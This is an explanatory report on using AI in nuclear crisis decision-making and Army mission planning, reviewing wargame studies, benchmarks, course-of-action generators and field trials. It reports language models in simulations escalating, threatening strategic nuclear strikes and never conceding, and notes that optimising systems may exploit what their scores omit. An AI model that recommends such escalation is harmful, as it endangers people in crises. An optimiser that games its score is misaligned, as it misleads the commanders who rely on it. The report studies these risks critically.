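Boyd wanted to make the enemy panic in battle, but a government in a crisis with another nuclear-armed state may want above all to avoid causing panic, because frightened leaders might strike first.

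Deciding faster can hurt in a crisis because people need time to interpret signals and check warnings. If one government pulls its bombers back from a border as a signal, its rival has to notice the move and judge whether it is sincere. An officer who sees a missile on a warning screen has to check it against another sensor. Leaders may also want to wait before they retaliate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow a problem down so that cooler heads can prevail. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis ran to 43 hours. Payne also cites James Johnson, who argued in 2023 that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends.

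Fear of the other side's speed can make this worse. A government that believes its rival can attack within an hour has a reason to put its forces on alert, give junior officers authority to fire, or attack first. The rival sees these preparations and has the same reasons to hurry.

Supporters of AI reply that faster understanding can reduce panic. The Northern Command officer who promised "more time and more options" also told reporters that the tool would show competitors' daily activity at their airfields and command posts. Leaders who know the normal pattern are less likely to mistake an exercise for an attack. If they understand early what is happening, they have time to wait. However, the officer was describing the tool's purpose, not how leaders had used it in a crisis.

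Both arguments can be right, because a government's time to think depends on its rival's speed as well as its own. Suppose a rival needs 12 hours to attack once its preparations become visible. The government needs four hours to understand them and four to ready its own forces, which leaves four hours to think. If AI halves the time each task takes, the government has eight hours to think. If the rival then uses AI to attack within six hours, the government has only two. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how both sides can adopt AI to gain time and end up with less.

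It therefore matters which tasks the software speeds up. A tool that checks a missile warning in two minutes instead of ten gives its owner eight more minutes to decide and takes little time from anyone else, whereas a tool that speeds up an attack leaves the rival less time to think. But one system may do both, and the rival cannot see which use its owner intends.

### Language models as crisis leaders

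Researchers have had language models play leaders in simulated crises. These games show what a model might recommend if a staff asked it for options, but they don't measure how a human leader copes with less time.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. Some simulations began in peace, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested showed some escalation, and most escalated even from a peaceful start. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. They escalated in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Rivera and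 colleagues warned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also now old.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate similar teams in the same two-move game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. In the first move, the models escalated more than the experts, and GPT-3.5 in particular tended to let a new AI weapon fire automatically. The second move showed no clear pattern.

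Lamparth and colleagues also found a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions, and describing the players as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This may be as serious a defect as the aggression for a commander who needs officers to challenge a plan.

### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned them scores of up to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

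Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones for use on a battlefield, appeared in 95 per cent of the games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

The result most relevant to speed is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with deadlines. Its highest-scoring action had a median score of 175 in open-ended games, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with a deadline, which is above the level at which a model threatens a strategic nuclear strike. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with deadlines. In one game with a deadline, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier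 restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

The experiment cannot establish that time pressure makes models reckless, because the deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think before each one. A player that is losing on the last turn has little to lose by gambling, however long it thinks. Payne also built the deadlines into particular crisis stories, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. The rules rewarded escalation as well, because the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

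The accidents in his games are better evidence of the need for time. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning out more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, each time because an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. After a real accident, one government would need time to explain what had happened, and the other to decide whether to believe it.

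A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online national security publication, disputes claims that Payne's study proves AI will open new paths to escalation. It argues that language models playing wargames provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind conflict. Games also give human players a strong bias towards action, according to another War on the Rocks passage. The commentary's objection is sound against anyone who uses the games to predict what presidents will do, but it has less force if a staff plans to ask one of these models for advice.

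### Asking for advice instead of playing a game

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and asked which of a few options a state should choose. It varied the state and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

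Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from counting answers instead of whole games. If turns were independent, a player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. But the three models in Payne's study each used them in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, so the rules and the rivalry probably mattered too.

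The most useful finding for a staff in a hurry is that a model often changes its answer when asked the same escalation question again. The five answers to a question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once wouldn't see this variation. Asking several times is an easy precaution, but agreement doesn't make the advice safe. Gemini was the most consistent model and also the one that most often recommended nuclear use.

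The models' answers also depended on which state they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines. When they told the models that the state's survival was at risk and raised a strategic strike as an option, the rate rose significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

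The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison. Its fixed options leave out private signals, consultation with allies and requests for more information. Leaders would have to skip steps like these if they had less time, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would recommend taking the time for them.

Small changes in presentation can greatly change what a model recommends. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in an invented conflict, changing only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

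In Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 valid decisions across three geopolitical scenarios. Payne suggested that the language of diplomacy prompted them to act responsibly, and he called earlier warnings about escalation "overly simplistic". About six months later, his nuclear games gave the opposite impression. A staff therefore cannot assume that a model that was cautious in one test will be cautious in their headquarters. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as people will use it, with the same instructions, documents and tools.

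## What would AI do in an Army planning staff?

Most proposals for AI in Army planning keep the seven steps of the MDMP and use software for part of the work. In the most cautious proposals, the software would sort documents and draft orders. In others, it would also propose and rank courses of action. In the most ambitious, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little prompting) would keep revising the plan after the commander has approved it.

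### One order through the seven steps

Suppose the brigade that has to seize the bridge receives a long order from its division. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three captains of the 101st Airborne Division describe how their brigade staff used AI tools on such an order during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose software for every planning step. They work in South Korea but draw largely on US doctrine, and they have not yet tested their design. The table combines both sources.

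| Step | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | The division's order and supporting documents | Finds tasks, limits and deadlines in the text | A list that helps the staff write its first warning order |
| Mission analysis | The order, intelligence reports, maps, drone images | Extracts the main facts and adds the latest sightings of the enemy | A draft analysis and a map of known and suspected enemy positions |
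| Course of action development | The analysis, the brigade's own units, possible routes | Combines units, routes and targets in different ways | Several candidate courses of action |
| Course of action analysis | The candidates and the enemy's most likely plan | Plays each candidate against that plan in a simulation | Estimated losses and chances of success |
| Comparison and approval | The simulation results | Ranks the candidates and displays the reasons | A recommendation, which the commander may reject |
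| Orders production | The chosen course of action, as text or recorded speech | Drafts the order in the Army's format | A draft order, a timeline and a table of what each unit does when |

Only part of the work in the first two steps is simple extraction. The division's order might require the brigade to hold the bridge by dawn on Thursday, and software can copy this specified task from the page. But the order might not mention that the brigade has to clear a minefield to get there, so software would have to infer that implied task.

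*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis. Each model analysed ten invented crises, with ten to twelve documents for each, and experts had listed 1,257 points to check in the answers. In one scenario, US forces protect Cuban civilians while holding a plan for regime change that the President has not approved. A good analysis has to keep the protection mission separate from that plan and point out the tension between them.

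The best model got 62 per cent of the points right. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58 per cent for required points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent for those that needed several facts to be combined, and 33 per cent for judgements that the models had to infer. The models did well at carrying forward limits on the operation (72 per cent) and badly at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding (31 per cent), such as whether the bridge can carry tanks. About 60 per cent of the missed points were omissions, which are hard for a tired officer to notice because the draft contains no wrong sentence to correct.

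Another language model graded the benchmark answers, although it agreed with a panel of four planners about as well as they agreed with one another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no analyses written by human staffs for comparison, so nobody knows whether a real brigade staff would score above 62 per cent. Most of the team works for Scale AI, which is developing planning software for the Pentagon, but the results are not favourable to such products.

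The captains' plans officer worked out courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer rather than asking AI for them. He then talked through the chosen scheme for about twenty minutes while a transcription tool recorded him, and another tool turned the transcript into a draft order. The captains consider this the most important use of AI they found, because officers tend to think aloud and their intent gets lost when someone else has to turn their words into formal paragraphs.

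Software could also save work when the plan changes. If the brigade delays the crossing by an hour, the staff have to reschedule the artillery, boats and ambulances and update the entries for each in several documents. The captains used AI to draft timelines and matrices, which let officers spend more of their effort judging whether the plan was good.

Officers are also learning to build such tools themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes students at the Army's Command and General Staff College making them for mission analysis, medical support and wargaming. One group used an AI agent to map what an enemy force depended on and where an attack would disrupt it most. Instructors insist that students learn the planning process before using AI to speed it up, because otherwise they cannot recognise a bad output. The college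 has also tried language models in staff wargames, and Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) presents that experiment as a model for the wider Army.

### How a course-of-action generator works

COA-GPT, a 2024 prototype from the Army Research Laboratory, is a simple example of a generator. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, built it on versions of GPT-4, which are now long out of date, but the basic design is still useful for understanding newer proposals. It works in five stages:

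1. The staff enter the mission, the terrain and a list of units. In the test, a force had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and take an objective on the far side. The list gave the exact position of every unit, including the enemy's.
2. The software adds standing instructions. These tell the model to assist a commander and to give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or attack a particular enemy unit. They also include a few lines of doctrine, such as a list of the forms of manoeuvre.
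3. The model returns a named course of action with a short explanation and a command for each unit.
4. An officer looks at the plan on a map and asks for changes in ordinary language. The model then writes a new version.
5. Once the officer approves the plan, the software runs it several times in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and counts the results.

Everything specific to a battle is in the prompt, so COA-GPT needs no new training for each battle and adapts much faster than earlier systems. One method that Goecks and Waytowich compared it with needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this single scenario, whereas COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds.

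The instructions also require the model to explain why its plan is feasible and why the gains justify the risk. But the model writes this explanation at stage 3, before the simulator has run, so an officer may read that the risk is acceptable when no calculation supports that claim.

The simulator's main score works like this:

score = 10 × (friendly units advancing over a bridge + enemy units destroyed − friendly units retreating over a bridge − friendly units lost)

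Suppose one plan gets 14 of the 16 friendly units across, destroys 15 enemy units and loses 8 friendly units. It scores 10 × (14 + 15 − 8) = 210. A more careful plan gets 12 units across, destroys 10 enemy units and loses 1 friendly unit. It also scores 210, although the first plan loses half the force. If the commander doubles the penalty for each friendly loss, the first plan falls to 130 and the second only to 200. The weights can determine which plan scores higher, so someone has to choose them deliberately.

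When AI generates plans, a commander can apply their priorities through the prompt, the weights in the scoring formula and the final choice of plan. In COA-GPT, the officer controlled the prompt and the final choice, but the researchers had fixed the weights. As they describe it, the formula gives no points for taking the objective, even though that was the mission, and it leaves out time, ammunition, civilians and the state of the bridges. In the brigade's case, a plan that wrecked the bridge after the tanks had crossed would lose no points.

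The test results also need careful interpretation. The best version of COA-GPT scored only 3.4 per cent below a human expert on average, but it lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier AI methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle. The test therefore compared a fixed plan with a person controlling units by mouse and keyboard, and it did not measure the expert's planning ability. The enemy was also undemanding, since it held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol.

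COA-GPT scored better after human feedback, but the feedback contained much of the plan. The officer's second comment told the model to send only the scout unit to one bridge and to split the other ground units into two groups that would advance on the enemy's artillery. This is a fair use of the tool, which turned two sentences into commands for 16 units, but it makes the higher score weaker evidence that the model can produce good tactics on its own.

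### What the newer design adds

Park and colleagues would use AI to map enemy units for planners from incomplete information. Image recognition would find units in photographs and video, language software would read reports, and other models would follow data that changes over time. The system would combine the results on a map, with solid lines for observed units and dashed lines for suspected ones. It would place the suspected units using the enemy's doctrine and the terrain. For example, if the enemy usually puts artillery behind a ridge, the software would draw a dashed battery behind the nearest suitable ridge.

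This is more realistic than COA-GPT's perfect information, but it means the simulation uses a guess on the map as an input. If the enemy has hidden its guns in the town instead, the simulation will test every candidate plan against a battery in the wrong place. Park and colleagues accept that an inaccurate picture leads to flawed plans, and want the display to explain how it reached each result.

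The simulation would then test the brigade's options against the most likely enemy plan, which can favour the wrong option. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the enemy stays at the bridge and a 30 per cent chance that it counterattacks. A drive up the road succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the enemy stays and 20 per cent if it counterattacks. For a crossing upstream, the figures are 70 and 60 per cent. The drive does better against the most likely plan, but the crossing is more likely to succeed overall, at 67 per cent compared with 62.

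Park and colleagues also think that current AI could generate all possible courses of action if it had good data on routes, the enemy and friendly forces. This is possible only for the smallest problems. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, ways just to assign COA-GPT's 16 units to its four bridges. A generator has to pick a few options to compare, so the commander never sees most of them. A human staff also narrows the options, usually to two or three, but its officers can say what else they considered and dropped.

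Park and colleagues list chance of success, expected damage and reliability as criteria for ranking options, but they give no rule for trading one against another. Someone would have to supply weights like those in the COA-GPT example, or leave the criteria separate for the commander to weigh.

More recent work connects the simulator more closely to the generator. *IFPV* (2026) pairs language-model planning with a demanding simulation that returns numerical feedback. It criticises earlier systems that might check only whether a plan read plausibly, which is a danger when a language model both writes a plan and narrates the battle that tests it. A separate simulator avoids this problem, but a system that keeps revising a plan to raise its score will also exploit whatever the score leaves out.

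### Clerk, partner or planner

Many Army officers who write about AI would begin with clerical work. The captains report that Major Michael Zequeira and Colonel Jason Adler argued in Military Review, an Army journal, that AI's most immediate value is in relieving staffs while leaving judgement to people. The captains would use AI heavily to extract tasks, draft orders and critique a finished plan. They would not let it write the commander's intent or choose the decisive operation unless a person had explicitly validated the result. This follows how Army doctrine divides work between commander and staff.

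*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) proposes that AI take part in mission command itself, through "a dialogue between man and machine". A soldier would tell an algorithm the objective, its purpose and any limits, as a commander now tells a subordinate. The algorithm would return an estimate of whether the available forces could do the job.

Such a dialogue works only if both sides understand the words the same way. Two officers who have trained together know roughly how much risk "seize the bridge quickly" allows. Jensen and Kwon therefore want the Army to record decisions from map exercises and wargames and use them as reference points for the software. This is close to Boyd's idea of building a common outlook through shared experience. But recorded decisions would include the habits of the officers who made them, and the Army would have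 to decide which habits the software should copy.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) focuses on what each level of command sees. It proposes sending detailed data up from the field and short, selected information back down. Software would first organise the raw reports, then reduce them to what each commander needs. Instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander might get one message saying that the main supply route is compromised and recommending another within four hours. AI agents could also propose ranked courses of action, as "options, not directives".

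The single message would be easier to use, but it contains a recommendation as well as a summary. The commander cannot tell from it whether the other route is safer, shorter or simply the only one in the database. Matei and Reed want commanders to be able to review the evidence behind an alert, which in practice means keeping the 40 reports within easy reach.

None of this works if the data is stuck in separate systems. The Army's main effort to fix that is Next Generation Command and Control, a programme to put hardware, software and applications on one shared data layer. Officers now copy fuel, ammunition and enemy positions between spreadsheets, but with a shared layer a planning tool could read them all from the same place. Matei and Reed write that the programme sped up communication and improved decisions in a large Army experiment, Project Convergence Capstone 5, but they rely on the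 Army's own news report from March 2025 and give no figures. Breaking Defense, a trade publication they cite, reported that month that the Army planned to deploy the data layer at division level before its next such experiment. In December 2025, Matei and Reed still counted the programme as under development.

The most ambitious proposal comes from Scale AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in the idea. Its employees Tadross and Jonker (2026) complain in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that US operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. Through a planning project called Thunderforge, the company wants teams of specialised AI agents to run thousands of simulations overnight and produce "living plans" that update automatically as the battle changes. Commanders would set the intent and supervise the system instead of reviewing each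 piece of data, a role the company calls "on the loop".

Tadross and Jonker describe what agents "will be designed" to do and report no results for Thunderforge. They separate capabilities that are ready for use from those that still need research, but do not say which group includes living plans. Nine months later, on a benchmark from their company, the best model got more than a third of the points in a mission analysis wrong. That test gave each model a single prompt, and a team of agents that checked one another's work might do better. The team would need to, because an overnight run of thousands of simulations would carry any mistake in the mission analysis into every result.

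If the brigade commander approves a night crossing and the software later repairs the plan by moving the crossing two miles upstream, is it still the plan the commander approved? Changing the timing by five minutes may not matter, but changing which battalion takes the heaviest risk clearly does. A platoon with 21 hours to prepare also cannot rehearse a crossing that moves every hour. Someone would have to limit what the agents may change without approval.

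Some writers even expect commanders to end up carrying out valid AI strategies that no human can understand. Military Strategy Magazine points out that such predictions assume language models are suitable for military planning.

### Can a score capture a war plan?

The main objection of principle is that war is hard to score. Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, develops this objection in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* through a detailed criticism of COA-GPT. He starts from three of Clausewitz's arguments: numbers leave out courage, the will to fight and the commander's skill; the enemy reacts, so nobody can be sure what an action will cause; and much of the information available in war is wrong.

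In COA-GPT's test environment, units never lost morale, the enemy followed a script, and the map was always correct. Gallitelli warns that such a system may produce plans that are perfect for the simulation but fail in the real world. He also worries that precise scores will lead commanders to underestimate factors the software cannot measure.

Gallitelli's historical example is the Vietnam War, in which the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figure to please their superiors, and it was a poor guide to the enemy's determination. In a later study, only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. COA-GPT also counts enemy losses, and Gallitelli fears this would favour plans that destroy the most units over those that get round the enemy with less fighting.

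The simulator most resembles the body count in that staffs might adjust their plans to suit its scoring rule. An officer who knows that the software rewards destroyed enemy units may stop proposing a quiet crossing upstream. The resemblance is only partial, since the body count also failed because people had reasons to falsify it, whereas a simulator counts simulated losses accurately.

Gallitelli accepts that force ratios and casualty estimates help a staff judge how many troops a task requires. He also credits COA-GPT with three advantages: it can produce dozens of options where a human staff manages two or three, it keeps to standard doctrine when officers are tired or inexperienced, and it could allow smaller headquarters that are harder for an enemy to find.

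He proposes a "COA-GPT 2.0" that would account for uncertainty. It would run each plan many times with random variations, revise its estimates as reports arrived, and allow for seeing only part of the battlefield. A commander would get a range of outcomes with a level of confidence, instead of the prototype's single score. The software would also keep adjusting its advice during the battle.

This would answer much of the objection about uncertainty if the probabilities had some basis. Planners have plenty of data on how fast a truck drives, but very little on whether a particular enemy company will run away at night. The objection about moral factors would remain, because even with perfect probabilities the brigade commander would have to judge how many soldiers an intact bridge is worth. That depends on what the operation is for and what the commander is prepared to answer for.

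Software can combine a division's order, 40 reports and a map much faster than a staff can, but that does not mean AI will speed up planning as a whole. The software cannot establish from those documents whether opening the road on Thursday matters more than keeping the battalion fit to fight on Friday. It can apply a priority that somebody has given it or suggest one based on patterns in earlier plans, but those plans may have had different purposes.

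Supporters of AI reply that they do not want software to make that choice. Park and colleagues would leave final authority with the commander, and Matei and Reed describe AI as a digital counterpart to the staff that leaves command to people. They argue that AI should be compared with today's staffs, which run short of time, miss things and are overwhelmed by data. The captains from Fort Polk add that the hours they saved on clerical work gave the commander and staff more time to understand the problem and weigh the risks. If so, AI could strengthen the judgement that Gallitelli wants to protect.

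That reply is persuasive for drafting and sorting, where a person has already made the important choices. It is weaker for a system that ranks courses of action, because the ranking depends on priorities that somebody built in earlier. Commanders could reduce this problem by setting the weights themselves and checking how changes to them affect the ranking.

War on the Rocks gives a different reason why the results have so far fallen short of the enthusiasm. It argues that the problem is "rarely technical", and that planning teams designed before generative AI will make little use of the new tools unless they change how they work. The benchmark results suggest that part of the problem is still technical, at least when a task requires inference. But the captains found one use that needed little from the model except good questions. Their executive officer asked an AI tool to look for weak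 points and took its questions into a staff meeting. One question, which the staff had to answer themselves, was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

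## What have trials of AI in planning found?

The captains at Fort Polk believe that AI gave their commander more time to think. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force have also tried AI on planning problems with students, staff officers and air battle managers, who direct aircraft from radar screens. In most of the trials that timed the work, people produced documents or options faster with software. It is much harder to tell whether anyone made better decisions, because few trials had a fair comparison and no organiser has described using graders who did not know whether a person or a machine had done the work.

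### Three orders at Fort Polk

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division completed three brigade orders during its exercise, each in about 23 hours. The captains write in their Modern War Institute article that this met the one-third rule, so the brigade must have had at least 69 hours before each operation. The staff also sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour of receiving the division's order. At the bridge, a battalion could then start looking for boats about 22 hours before the full plan arrived.

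One of the orders gives some idea of where the time went. The plans officer began dictating his scheme for a defence in the twelfth hour, and the staff had a first draft about 50 minutes later. That leaves roughly ten hours between the draft and the finished order. The captains do not say how the staff spent them, but the errors they found in AI output help explain why a draft still needs so much work:

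- wrong unit designations, which could give a task to the wrong battalion;
- inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that units use to coordinate an advance;
- invented names for control measures, such as boundaries and checkpoints, that sounded plausible but did not exist in the original order;
- time and distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes.

The captains call this danger "hidden confidence" because the text is polished and has no warning of its errors. If a draft allows an hour for the boats to cross the river but they need only 30 minutes, the brigade's own guns will still be shelling the far bank when the first platoon lands.

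The section chiefs on the staff caught these errors, and the captains credit training and discipline rather than luck. But it is impossible to tell from a list of caught errors how many the chiefs missed. A second group of readers could help to estimate that number. Suppose the chiefs find 20 errors, and exercise coaches who read the same drafts separately find 10, of which 8 are also on the chiefs' list. Catching 8 of the coaches' 10 suggests that the chiefs caught about 80 per cent of all the errors. The total would then be about 25, with about five still in the orders. The captains give no counts and do not say how long the checking took.

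The captains also had no second staff planning the same operations without AI. They write that 23 hours is much faster than most brigades manage in these exercises. Pitts's experience of slow staffs makes that plausible, but the captains give no times for other brigades or for their own before it had the tools. Officers worked out the courses of action by hand, so the exercise tested whether AI could help with clerical work and critique plans, but not whether it could devise them. The tools also had a reliable connection to an unclassified network, which a brigade at war might not have.

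### Fourteen students against two

The Army's Command and General Staff College compared two teams, as Weist and Kepley report in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026). Fourteen students did mission analysis the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two other students worked on the same scenario with AI agents they built on Vantage, a Palantir platform. One agent listed tasks, limits and shortages, another analysed the enemy and the terrain, and others combined the results and wrote the briefing. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025.

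The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours in total. The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents, for a total of 4 person-hours. Even if the 14 students had each spent an hour checking the AI's work, the total would have been only 18 person-hours.

The quality scores are harder to interpret. The AI's briefing reached 60 per cent "equivalence" to the students' version, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on graphics. Its section on the enemy and the terrain scored only 30 per cent, because the agents could describe a map but not draw one. On this scale, 100 per cent means an exact match with the students' version, so the AI would lose marks even for improvements, such as its mission statement, which Weist and Kepley thought was clearer. They do not say who scored the briefings or whether the scorers knew which team had written each one. Both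 had ties to the college, where Weist teaches and Kepley was a student.

The AI's briefing also lacked some elements, including risk assessments. Weist and Kepley blame gaps in the instructions, which a staff could fix next time. But the commander at the bridge would have received a well-written briefing that did not help them choose between risking the bridge and risking the soldiers.

Weist and Kepley acknowledge that a coherent AI draft can hide conflicting priorities that a human staff would bring out by arguing, but they say human checks reduce this danger. Their experiment offers little evidence for that, since they report no test of whether the pair could find errors in the agents' work.

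In a separate wargame at the college, 32 students used an AI agent to determine the outcomes of their courses of action. According to *More than a buzzword*, published by the military's media service, DVIDS, they played nine turns in a day instead of the usual two or so with dice. Each turn took about 20 minutes, and the agent returned about a page and a half of results. The extra turns gave the students more chances to find weaknesses in their plans, and the organisers say the agent exposed blind spots. The organisers did not report whether the agent's results were more realistic than those from dice, or whether the final plans were better.

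### Who uses the tool, and on what?

Planners may be most drawn to AI where they are least able to check its answers. In four exercises in 2024–25, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave some students access to a language model. Chapa and Cantu (2025) found in *Human-Machine Planning* that students used it mostly in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and more readily outside their own specialities. One Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the largest exercise, where more students worked in their own fields, students often found its answers redundant.

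An artillery officer who asks AI about supply can learn the basics quickly, but may not notice if it gets a truck's fuel consumption wrong. The Fort Polk section chiefs caught errors in their own areas of responsibility. A smaller headquarters that uses AI to replace missing specialists would have fewer people who could check the AI's work.

Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and the vendor's usage records, so they could not measure the quality of the plans. Fewer students used the tool in the later steps, and those who did reported better answers. Practice may have helped, or students who were already getting good answers may have been more likely to keep using it. Students often asked one another instead of the tool. Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to build in points where they must consult AI, but some of the students' conversations may have served the purpose of a planning team, which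 is to make officers with different knowledge test one another's ideas.

### A 36 per cent claim

The trial with the most promising design is the hardest to assess. A notice headed *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that a "leading defense research organization" compared planning teams using AI with control groups. The AI teams reportedly completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output of equal or higher quality. The notice names neither the organisation nor a published study, and it promotes an e-book by Scale AI about its Thunderforge project.

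Scale AI makes a broader claim in its advertising, promising in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 per cent. But mission analysis is only one of the seven planning steps and takes 30 per cent of a staff's planning time under the Army's suggested split. Cutting it by 36 per cent would therefore save about 11 per cent of the total, or about two and a half hours for a brigade with 24 hours to plan. This would still be worth having if staff did not spend all the time saved checking the output.

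### A flawed plan at the War College

AI can also slow a team down. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a Pacific wargame that a team played at the Army War College on 18 July 2025. The organisers had discouraged the players from using AI at the start because of what they had seen in earlier games. Once AI was allowed, the players immediately asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network, for a solution. Its plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources.

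The players realised this half an hour into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted late and nearly lost.

Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the delay to automation bias and to anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first proposal one sees. The player's remark is good evidence that at least one person deferred to the AI. The evidence that the team anchored on the plan because it came from an AI is weaker, since a team can also stick with a bad first plan from a persuasive officer. To test whether the plan's source mattered, the organisers would have to give another team the same flawed plan and say that a human officer had written it.

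The result was different in a crisis exercise on 1 July, when trainee Army strategists had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so that recommendation did not determine how forcefully they wanted to respond. The difference also fits Lamparth and colleagues' finding that models escalated more than human experts in the first move of their game.

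Neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan, a serious omission in a crisis between China and the United States. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model cannot reason "abductively", meaning that it cannot come up with a possibility that has no precedent in its data. That conclusion goes too far, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about China and Taiwan, and the students missed the connection too. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the model's output stayed within the topics they covered. Even so, the omission is a problem for staffs that expect AI to find what they have missed.

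Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now old. Newer models usually work through intermediate steps before they answer, can run a program to check a calculation, and can handle much more text at once. Such a model might well have flagged that the Pacific plan needed more ships or fuel than the team had. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found in 2026 that omissions remain a problem. Better models also won't necessarily make people less deferential, because users have more reason to trust a model that is usually right, even when it is wrong.

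### Thousands of options for the Air Force

The Air Force has published the most numerical results, from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. In each round, programmers had a week or two to build software for one part of a battle manager's job. Battle managers make decisions about aircraft and weapons over minutes rather than planning a full brigade operation, so the results do not transfer directly to the Army's military decision-making process (MDMP).

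The first round took place in April 2025. Battle managers worked through a simulated fight with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software, which suggested actions to take on something on the map, such as attacking or rescuing it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, gives initial results in which average decision time fell to about a seventh and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". The crews used the software in their second fight, so practice may account for some of the gain. The organisers could have checked this by having half the crews start with the software.

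The second round, in July 2025, involved choosing the best available weapon for a known target. The Pentagon reported in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* that machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Officials again said the machines were as accurate as people. They added that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of one company's recommendations that were valid from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

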